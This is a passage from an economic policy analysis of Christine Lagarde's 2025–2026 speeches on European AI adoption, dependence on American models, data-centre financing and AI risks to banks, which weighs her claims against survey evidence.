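In Bratislava, Lagarde said European firms were adopting generative AI "on a similar scale" to American ones. She gave no source, but a survey published the month before by the European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, supports the comparison. It found that 37% of EU firms and 36% of American firms used generative AI (EIB, 2025). Among firms using AI, however, 81% in the United States applied it to more than two activities, compared with 55% in Europe, according to the same survey as reported in Supply Chain Digital's *EU Firms Betting Big on Green and Digital Supply Chains*.

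The gap is clearer among workers. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) asked workers in the United States and six European countries the same questions. Early in 2026, 43% of the Americans and 32% of the Europeans used generative AI at work. Americans spent 5.2% of all working hours using it, about twice the share in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than three times that in Germany, France and Italy. Since the previous spring, use had risen by 3.6 points in the United States but by 1.1 points or less in Germany, France and Italy.

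Official surveys of firms are harder to compare. In early 2025, 7% of American firms and 4% of EU firms used AI to produce goods or services. About 20% of EU firms used AI for any purpose, and Bick and colleagues project 34% for American firms, based on how the two measures relate in Europe. But when the US Census Bureau asked the broader question that November, only 17% of firms said yes, which would put the United States behind the EU. Bick and colleagues think the bureau's question misses many users because it gives a few examples of AI, while the European question lists eight technologies. They may be right, but the 34% is a projection, and the worker survey is better evidence.

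The ECB's own research does not settle the matter in Lagarde's favour. In July 2026, Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues found in *Adoption and investment in AI across the euro area* that about 70% of euro area firms used AI, which they compared with a similar 70% in a survey of executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Within that survey, Bick and colleagues report a gap between the United States, at 78%, and Germany, at 65%. Only 7% of euro area firms described their use as significant. Outside information technology and research, Ferrando and colleagues found little sign that users were more productive than non-users. Lane had said in March that AI deployment was "significantly lower in Europe".

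So Lagarde was about right on how many firms had tried generative AI, but wrong if she meant how much they use it, which is what her productivity scenarios depend on.

Differences in occupation, industry, firm size and workers' characteristics account for 55% of the gap in Bick and colleagues' analysis. When they also include whether employers encourage staff to use AI, they can account for nearly all of it. This statistical association does not prove that encouragement would close the gap. If it would, European managers could do much to narrow it without waiting for a capital markets union, though the reforms might still help by letting small firms grow.

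### Do falling prices favour late adopters?

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a company that would have to pay €130,000 to run a model on some task could wait a year and pay €10,000. It could also copy what had worked for firms that adopted AI earlier.

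Its American competitor would also get the lower price, and would have a year more practice. The model is often the smaller part of the cost. Firms have to retrain people and redesign their work before productivity improves, and measured productivity may even fall for a while. In *What separates firms that use AI intensively from firms that don't?*, Chaloupka, Lalinský and Lopez-Garcia (2026) found that intensive users in the euro area planned to put about 20% of their investment into AI. The obstacle to using AI more that firms named most often was a shortage of AI skills, which cheaper models will not fix.

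It is also unclear whether last year's model is good enough. Garicano and Saa-Requejo's strategy assumes that intelligence is becoming a commodity, with several companies selling much the same thing at falling prices. Pieter Garicano and Grimm (2026) reply on the same website, in *Nineteen thoughts on AI and Europe*, that they found the older Opus 4.8 "painful to use" after using Anthropic's Fable. They argue that in financial trading or legal work, slightly better performance can earn a much larger reward. That seems right for those fields. A factory checking parts for scratches has less to gain from the newest model, and for work like that, starting late is less of a disadvantage for Europe than it used to be.

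### Using foreign models without depending on them

If European firms adopt AI quickly, most will at first use AI developed outside Europe. EIB economists expect generative AI to deepen Europe's dependence on foreign technology. Lagarde conceded this danger in Bratislava and proposed several safeguards.

Companies would pool operational data in industrial "data spaces", such as Manufacturing-X and, for cars, Catena-X. They could then assemble training data that no single firm has, and Europe would own something that foreign AI companies need. The European Health Data Space would do the same with anonymised patient records. Europe would also keep a minimum capacity in chips and data centres, and use several suppliers so that no single failure could stop everything. The EU would use the size of its market to insist on interoperability and open standards. If every model accepts requests in the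 same format, a hospital can replace the one behind its diagnostic software without rebuilding the software or losing its records.

Most of this is close to what Garicano and Saa-Requejo proposed in July, including the example of Manufacturing-X. They pointed to the EU's payments law, which made banks open their systems to outside companies, creating competition without new banks. But they wanted to remove the parts of the EU's AI Act that govern manufacturing and health care, and Lagarde did not ask for this. They also thought it "fine" for Europe not to host data centres, whereas she wanted Europe to have a minimum of its own.

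Her addition matters because open standards protect a customer mainly against a single supplier. A hospital can switch if one American company raises its prices, but if Washington tells all American companies to stop supplying Europe, there may be no good enough alternative. A reserve of compute would help only if Europe also had a model to run on it, such as an open-weight model that anyone can download. Lagarde did not say how large the minimum should be or which models it would run.

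Advocates of European-built AI start from this gap. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a "CERN for AI", a jointly governed institution with compute on the scale of the leading laboratories. *Back to the future*, a policy paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations, also calls for a more ambitious EU plan to catch up. Their best argument is that a government's threat to withhold a model works only against people who have no substitute, so even a European model somewhat behind the best would weaken the threat. Two days before Bratislava, Lagarde had held up CERN as an example for joint research spending, but she did not propose an equivalent for AI.

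Pieter Garicano and Grimm argued the opposite in June 2026, just after the US government had barred foreigners from using Fable. They argue that Mexico, Argentina and Brazil lost decades trying to replace imports, while Singapore, Taiwan and South Korea grew rich by joining global manufacturing. Large European customers would also give American companies a reason to lobby against restrictions, as Nvidia has done over chip sales to China. They doubt that a European project would succeed when Meta is struggling despite spending more on chips this year than Germany spends on defence. Their warning that "the second mover earns nothing" is about companies that build models, so it is a much stronger argument against a European champion than against Lagarde's plan.

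Bruegel also thinks Europe would gain more from adopting AI than from developing its own, and that a developer's origin matters less than the rules it follows. Those rules can address worries about privacy or safety, but a company that follows all of them may still have to obey an order from its own government to stop serving Europe. The advocates of European AI therefore have the better argument on coercion, but the case for adoption is stronger on growth, because Europe would have to use a worse model every day to guard against a cut-off that might be rare.

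Garicano and Saa-Requejo have since decided that their first plan was incomplete. They had assumed that companies would appear to turn general-purpose AI into products for hospitals or factories, and Europe still has few of them. Their 2026 follow-up, *The Smart Second Mover, Part II*, proposes making public bodies early customers and letting foreign technology companies pay part of a digital tax by funding joint ventures with European partners. They cite China's car industry as a precedent. The state-owned partners in its joint ventures never learned to design competitive cars, but suppliers that had learned to meet the ventures' standards later sold the same high-quality parts to independent Chinese companies. They add in a footnote that all this changes if a single firm reaches artificial general intelligence.

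On 19 February 2026 a journalist asked what Europe must do to become self-reliant in AI. Lagarde (2026), in *Interview with Wall Street Journal*, replied that the AI companies need energy, data and customers on a huge scale, and that this "speaks to cooperation". She wanted traditional allies to agree on common standards so that these companies could operate across a market of 450 million people. Common standards would make Europe a more valuable customer but would not give it an alternative to these companies.

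### Manufacturing as Europe's advantage

Four days later, Lagarde (2026) accepted an award from American business economists with a speech, *Turning size into scale*. She said the "larger economic prize" might lie in applying AI across the economy, and that Europe could best do this in its factories. She accepted that current estimates of AI's effect on growth favour the United States, which is stronger in technology, finance and business services. But she expected the next wave to put AI into physical systems, and said Europe's industrial base "may turn out to be its most important asset".

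In Paris in 2024, she had called Europe's reliance on the same mature industries a trap. The two views are compatible if AI can make mature industries grow quickly again. Otherwise, AI would help European firms improve the products that had kept them in the trap.

Her evidence came from the EIB survey. Almost half of EU manufacturers used AI and big data, compared with less than a third of American manufacturers, and 55% used robotics, compared with 36% in the US. These leads are real, but the first figure combines AI with big data, which many factories were analysing long before chatbots, and it does not measure how much they rely on either. Chaloupka and colleagues found that intensive AI use was most common in services, especially information technology. Firms in that sector and in professional services used AI more intensively when they saw their peers investing in it, but the effect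 was not statistically significant among manufacturers.

Lagarde also said that firms using AI were seeing productivity gains of around 4%. The figure comes from *AI adoption, productivity and employment* (Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues, 2026). Because productive firms may simply be more likely to buy AI, the researchers assigned each EU firm the adoption rate of similar American firms, which its own productivity could hardly have influenced, to isolate the effect of AI. Their result is stronger evidence than a plain comparison of users and non-users, though it could still mislead if something else was raising productivity in the same kinds of firm in both the EU and the US. The 4% is a one-time rise in the level of productivity. The yearly gains in Lagarde's Bratislava scenarios would require many more firms to adopt AI and those already using it to keep finding more uses for it.

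## March to September 2026: from adopting AI to producing it

Over the winter, Lagarde had urged Europeans to quickly adopt AI that others built. By September 2026 she wanted them to produce some of it themselves, although in March she had set out much of the case against doing so.

### What self-sufficiency would cost

In her Bologna lecture of 5 March, *Technology, fragmentation and the new uncertainty*, Lagarde (2026) argued that AI needs open trade more than earlier technologies did. Ford could keep its whole production chain within Michigan in the 1920s, but no maker of AI chips can do the same today. China refines around 90% of critical minerals and rare earths, ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced circuits, American companies lead in chip design, and TSMC in Taiwan dominates final manufacturing.

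Lagarde cited an estimate that building self-sufficient chip supply chains in every major region would cost a combined $1 trillion or more upfront and raise prices by 35–65%. She gave no figure for Europe alone. The estimate comes from a 2021 report by Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' lobby, whose members profit from open trade. The report predates the AI boom, so the upfront cost is probably higher now.

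Her next reason was market size. She said that the largest training runs cost close to a billion dollars, while serving one more customer costs almost nothing. The second claim is wrong for current AI, because running a model for millions of people takes a great deal of compute. But training is still a fixed cost, and a developer that sold only in the EU would have to recover it from a fifth of the world AI market, while its global rivals could sell to the whole market. Lagarde concluded that "a national AI champion cannot survive on domestic demand alone".

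She also argued that restrictions on moving data across borders make models worse, because models learn better from larger and more diverse data. The main paper she cited for this, by Hoffmann and colleagues, is about how much data to use for a given amount of compute, so it supports the point about size but offers little evidence about diversity.

Lagarde expected fragmentation to start eroding AI "almost immediately", but her own figures so far are evidence against this. In 2025, AI investment accounted for about 42% of the growth in world goods trade, even though American tariffs reached their highest level since the 1930s.

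Her remedy was "layered cooperation": reforming the global institutions, building closer ties among allies, and reaching a minimum of agreement with rivals. Allies would favour each other's suppliers in public purchasing, coordinate export controls and invest together in research on the next critical technologies. Rivals might at least agree to keep essential goods moving during a crisis.

Lagarde noted that leading American technology companies earn around a quarter of their revenue in Europe. She used this to show that the companies need a global market, but it also suggests that Europe has some power over them. She took the figure from *Europe's trump cards* (Sigl-Gloeckner, 2026), which points out that a large GDP is no threat in itself. A government can only threaten to close its market or to withhold something the other side needs. Threatening to close the market to American AI models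 is awkward, since European firms already fear losing access to them. Europe would do better to target other American products, such as online advertising.

### The June restriction and the Venice speech

In April 2026 Anthropic itself decided to limit its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations because the model was so good at hacking, as Epoch AI recounted in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). On 9 June the company launched a related model, Fable 5, for general use. Before the end of the month, a US government order led Anthropic to restrict its newest models. Pieter Garicano and Grimm described the order at the time as a ban on foreigners using Fable.

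Access to the top models was still a problem for European companies in the autumn. On 1 October, the Dow Jones report *EZB/Lagarde* (Bentzien, 2026) said that the US authorities were restricting it.

The June order matters much more to Lagarde's argument than Anthropic's caution in April, because Washington could give the same order to all of Anthropic's American competitors. The order also weakens the hope that American companies' European revenue will protect Europe, since that revenue didn't prevent it. But the episode doesn't show that Washington would cut Europe off to win a trade dispute, which is the danger Lagarde came to stress.

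In Venice on 17 June, Lagarde said that financial crises had destroyed more jobs and savings than technology ever had, according to The Next Web's *ECB's Lagarde says AI could trigger financial crises* (2026). She said AI could cause one by creating "new concentrations of risk" among banks and by helping attackers. The ECB had tested 109 banks against a scenario of a severe AI-powered cyberattack, and the banks had since dealt with most of the weaknesses it found. Lagarde said she would write to their chief executives to make sure they understood that resilience would require serious investment. She has more authority on this than on most of her AI themes, because the ECB supervises the euro area's largest banks.

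She also called for global rules on AI modelled on the Cold War agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons. In Bologna she had already cited arms control as a precedent for dealing with rivals, and suggested starting with openness about the most dangerous capabilities and ways to manage incidents before they escalate.

The comparison helps Europe less than it seems to. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, five countries kept their nuclear weapons and nearly all the others promised never to build any, in return for help with civilian nuclear power. A similar bargain for AI would leave the strongest models with the United States and China, and Washington could describe its June order as non-proliferation. Europe would then need a guarantee of civilian access, and Lagarde complained three months after the order that it had none.

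### Two barriers to growth

In *Panel remarks about the European economy*, delivered at a World Economic Forum meeting in Geneva on 19 August, Lagarde (2026) returned to the domestic reforms. She found it encouraging that euro area firms expected to put about 9% of their investment in 2026 into AI, but she saw two obstacles to AI's spread.

One is that firms compete too much within national borders. Lagarde cited research by Baumann and colleagues, who found that when a firm thinks the share of its domestic competitors investing in AI is one percentage point higher, its own expected AI investment rate is about 0.6 points higher. The effect largely stops at the border. She inferred that removing barriers inside the EU would spread this competitive pressure across Europe.

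That may be right, but I would be cautious because the effect is very large. If the share of a firm's rivals that invest rose by ten percentage points, the firm's own rate would rise by six points, compared with an average of 9%. Firms in the same country and industry also face the same customers, subsidies and news, so some of them will invest at the same time without reacting to each other. Baumann and colleagues recommend making it easier to share knowledge across regions, which is a different remedy from more competition.

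The other obstacle is finance. According to the European Investment Bank, growing companies in the EU and in San Francisco raise similar amounts in their first five years, but by the tenth year the European ones have raised roughly 50% less. About 12% of the European companies have moved outside the EU, most often to the United States. San Francisco is a demanding comparison, and the gap with the average American city would presumably be smaller. But the gap appears when companies need much larger sums, which fits Lagarde's explanation. If European companies were simply worse, investors would probably hold back from the start.

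Lagarde named two EU measures that address these obstacles. "EU Inc." would apply to company law the 28th regime she had backed since 2024, and the market integration package would advance the capital markets union. EU leaders wanted agreement on the package by the end of 2026. In August, Euronews' *Overcome market fragmentation or miss the AI train, Lagarde warns the EU* (2026) reported that legislators expected to approve EU Inc. by then too, but governments remained divided on the package, particularly over central supervision of capital markets.

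### The Vienna speech

Lagarde made her strongest case for European production in a speech at the Hofburg palace in Vienna on 14 September, which the ECB published as *A new age of capital* (2026). She said the United States had produced 59 notable AI models in 2025 and China 35, while France and Britain had produced one each. She added that the United States hosts three quarters of the world's AI compute and Europe 5% (Stan, *Lagarde*, 2026).

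A year earlier she had counted 40 American models and three European ones, so the gap had widened. But the European numbers are so small that a second French model would have doubled France's total, and the count doesn't measure how widely each model is used. The compute shares are more informative, because no one can run AI at scale without data centres. Even these may overstate Europe's position, because they are based on where the machines are located. American companies own many of the data centres in Europe, and an order from Washington could also reach those.

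Within a few years, Lagarde said, AI will screen goods at borders, choose tax returns for audit, dispatch trains, monitor hospital patients and clear bank payments. A foreign government that withdrew access or changed the terms would disrupt every sector at once. She called this "leverage of a kind no trade partner has ever held over Europe", which a government could use in talks on tariffs or digital taxes.

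Lagarde's "ever" is too strong. In her own example from 2018, Washington threatened to shut European companies out of American finance, which could also have hurt almost any large business. And only 7% of euro area firms described their use of AI as significant this year, so a cut-off now would do limited damage. The leverage she described will exist if Europe adopts AI as fast as she wants it to.

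凤凰网's *拉加德：欧洲再不支棱，小心被中美切断AI供应* (2026), a Chinese account based on the Guardian's report, describes this "awkward choice" from her speech. Europe can adopt AI slowly, because it cannot protect its data, and give up growth. Or it can adopt AI quickly, depend heavily on other countries, and risk losing the freedom to organise its economy by its own values.

Lagarde wanted Europe to have models that were good enough for most tasks and ran in its own data centres. If Europe invested in these, she said, the threat of a cut-off would lose its force. She also wanted Europe to become indispensable in the AI supply chain, as ASML already is, so that anyone who cut Europe off would suffer as well. This applies the idea of mutual dependence from her 2025 speeches on independence. It offers Europe limited protection, because losing access to AI would hurt Europe sooner than retaliation would hurt the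 other side. A hospital would lose a model the day it was cut off, while a chip factory that could not buy new Dutch machines could keep using its old ones.

Europe already has too little data-centre capacity to meet its own demand, and Lagarde expected the shortfall to grow more than sixfold within a decade. She put the cost of closing the gap at up to €600 billion over ten years. Stan describes this as the cost of closing the gap in data centres, while News.at's *Lagarde und Van der Bellen fordern Kapitalmarktunion für KI* (2026) says it covers data centres and chips. The two accounts agree if "chips" means the processors inside the data centres. If it also means European chip factories, the figure looks low compared with the estimate she had used in Bologna.

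The gap of €60 billion a year is about 8% of the extra annual investment that Draghi called for and about 4% of the €1.4 trillion that Lagarde said Europeans save each year, so Europe has enough savings to cover it. She argued, as she had since 2024, that only an integrated capital market would bring those savings to European projects. News.at reported that the whole €1.4 trillion flows abroad, which is hard to reconcile with a third of European savings being in cash and deposits. Households in the euro area have about €440 billion invested in American technology companies.

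Lagarde compared this with the years before 1873, when European savings helped build America's railways. The comparison supports her complaint that Europeans are paying for someone else's infrastructure. But it also suggests a risk in her own proposal, because the railway boom ended in a crash and many investors lost their money. She acknowledged the risk on the American side, saying that technology companies were borrowing so much in Europe that they raised costs for other borrowers, and that a fall in their shares would hurt European pension funds. But if AI investment is close to a peak, this is also an expensive time for Europe to start building.

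Lagarde no longer presented the Draghi report as the main agenda. *Lagarde in Wien* (Ecker, 2026) reports her saying that Europeans had talked a great deal about the Draghi and Letta reports when discussing competitiveness, but that years had passed and financing AI must now be the top priority. Her means of financing it, a single capital market, still comes from those reports.

Her estimate of the benefits had also fallen, from 8% or 14% in her Bratislava scenarios to at most 4% over a decade, the top of the ECB staff's range. The lower estimate is more credible, but it means that Europe has less to lose by adopting AI slowly.

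### Has Lagarde abandoned the second-mover strategy?

Lagarde's Vienna speech extends her earlier plan more than it reverses it. She still wanted fast adoption, and she aimed for a model good enough for most tasks rather than one that beats the leaders. But she now thinks Europe needs models of its own. Her Bratislava speech had left open what would run on Europe's minimum of compute, and in Vienna she filled that gap with European models.

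The trillion dollars and higher prices that Lagarde cited in Bologna are the cost of making everything at home, which she never proposed, so they count less against the new plan than they first seem to. Europe would keep buying foreign chips. Washington could stop those sales too, but chips already installed in a European data centre would keep working for years, giving Europe time to negotiate or find another supplier.

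Her point about market size is more of a problem. If domestic demand cannot sustain a national champion, someone has to say who will pay for European models once they exist. A good-enough model costs less to train than a frontier model, and governments could guarantee some demand by buying it for hospitals and tax offices. But the accounts of the Vienna speech contain no budget for models, no named developer and no committed customers. Europe may not need to train its own model, since a foreign open-weight model keeps working once downloaded. Data centres are also expensive to run in Europe. Lagarde had said in Geneva that energy-intensive industries in the EU paid more than twice the American price for electricity last year.

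Rough arithmetic partly supports her claim that the threat would lose its force. Suppose AI has added 4% to output and European models can deliver three quarters of this gain. A cut-off would then reduce output by 1% instead of 4%, so the fallback would save 3% of output for each year a cut-off lasted. At €60 billion a year, the data centres would cost about 0.35% of EU GDP. If they earned nothing in normal times, they would be worth building only if Europe expected to be cut off for more than about one year in nine.

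In reality they would earn money every year by serving European customers. A sudden cut-off would also cost more than the lost gain, because firms would have given up their old ways of working. Both points favour Lagarde, and the case for more compute in Europe is good even if a cut-off is unlikely. The case for European models depends on how close they can come to the best ones, which Lagarde did not estimate.

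### Reactions and what Lagarde has said since

Ecker reports that the other speakers in Vienna mostly agreed with her. Alexander Van der Bellen, Austria's president, called for a real capital markets union. Sabine Herlitschka, who runs the Austrian arm of the chipmaker Infineon, said Europe should not be afraid to show its strength in microelectronics. Johannes Brandstetter of Emmi AI, an Austrian start-up that now belongs to the French developer Mistral, wanted less fragmented defence research, which he sees as a major driver of AI applications. Herlitschka and Brandstetter both work for companies that would gain from the spending Lagarde proposed. Shortly before the speech, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, had dismissed European AI as non-existent.

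In the discussion, Lagarde was asked about recent appeals by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX for regulation to slow AI development for safety reasons, which President Trump had rejected. She said there must of course be rules, but she did not believe the executives' statements. She may be right about their motives, but she had asked for international rules herself in June, and those would be easier to agree on if the leading companies supported them.

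On 1 October, apparently in the speech that the ECB published as *Where AI risks meet* (2026), she applied the argument to banks. Lenta.ru's *Европу призвали обзавестись собственным искусственным интеллектом* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports her warning that almost every institution may come to rely on a few models or developers to adjust its trading and find weaknesses in its systems, and that losing access could then seriously damage financial stability. According to 钛媒体's *欧洲央行行长拉加德：欧洲必须发展自身人工智能能力*, several other members of the ECB's Governing Council had warned against falling too far behind the United States.

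Banks are a difficult case for the plan she had presented in Vienna. A good-enough model can sort tax returns, but when a bank searches its own software for weaknesses, attackers with a better model may find them first. For this work, Europe would need either a model close to the frontier or a dependable right to use an American one.
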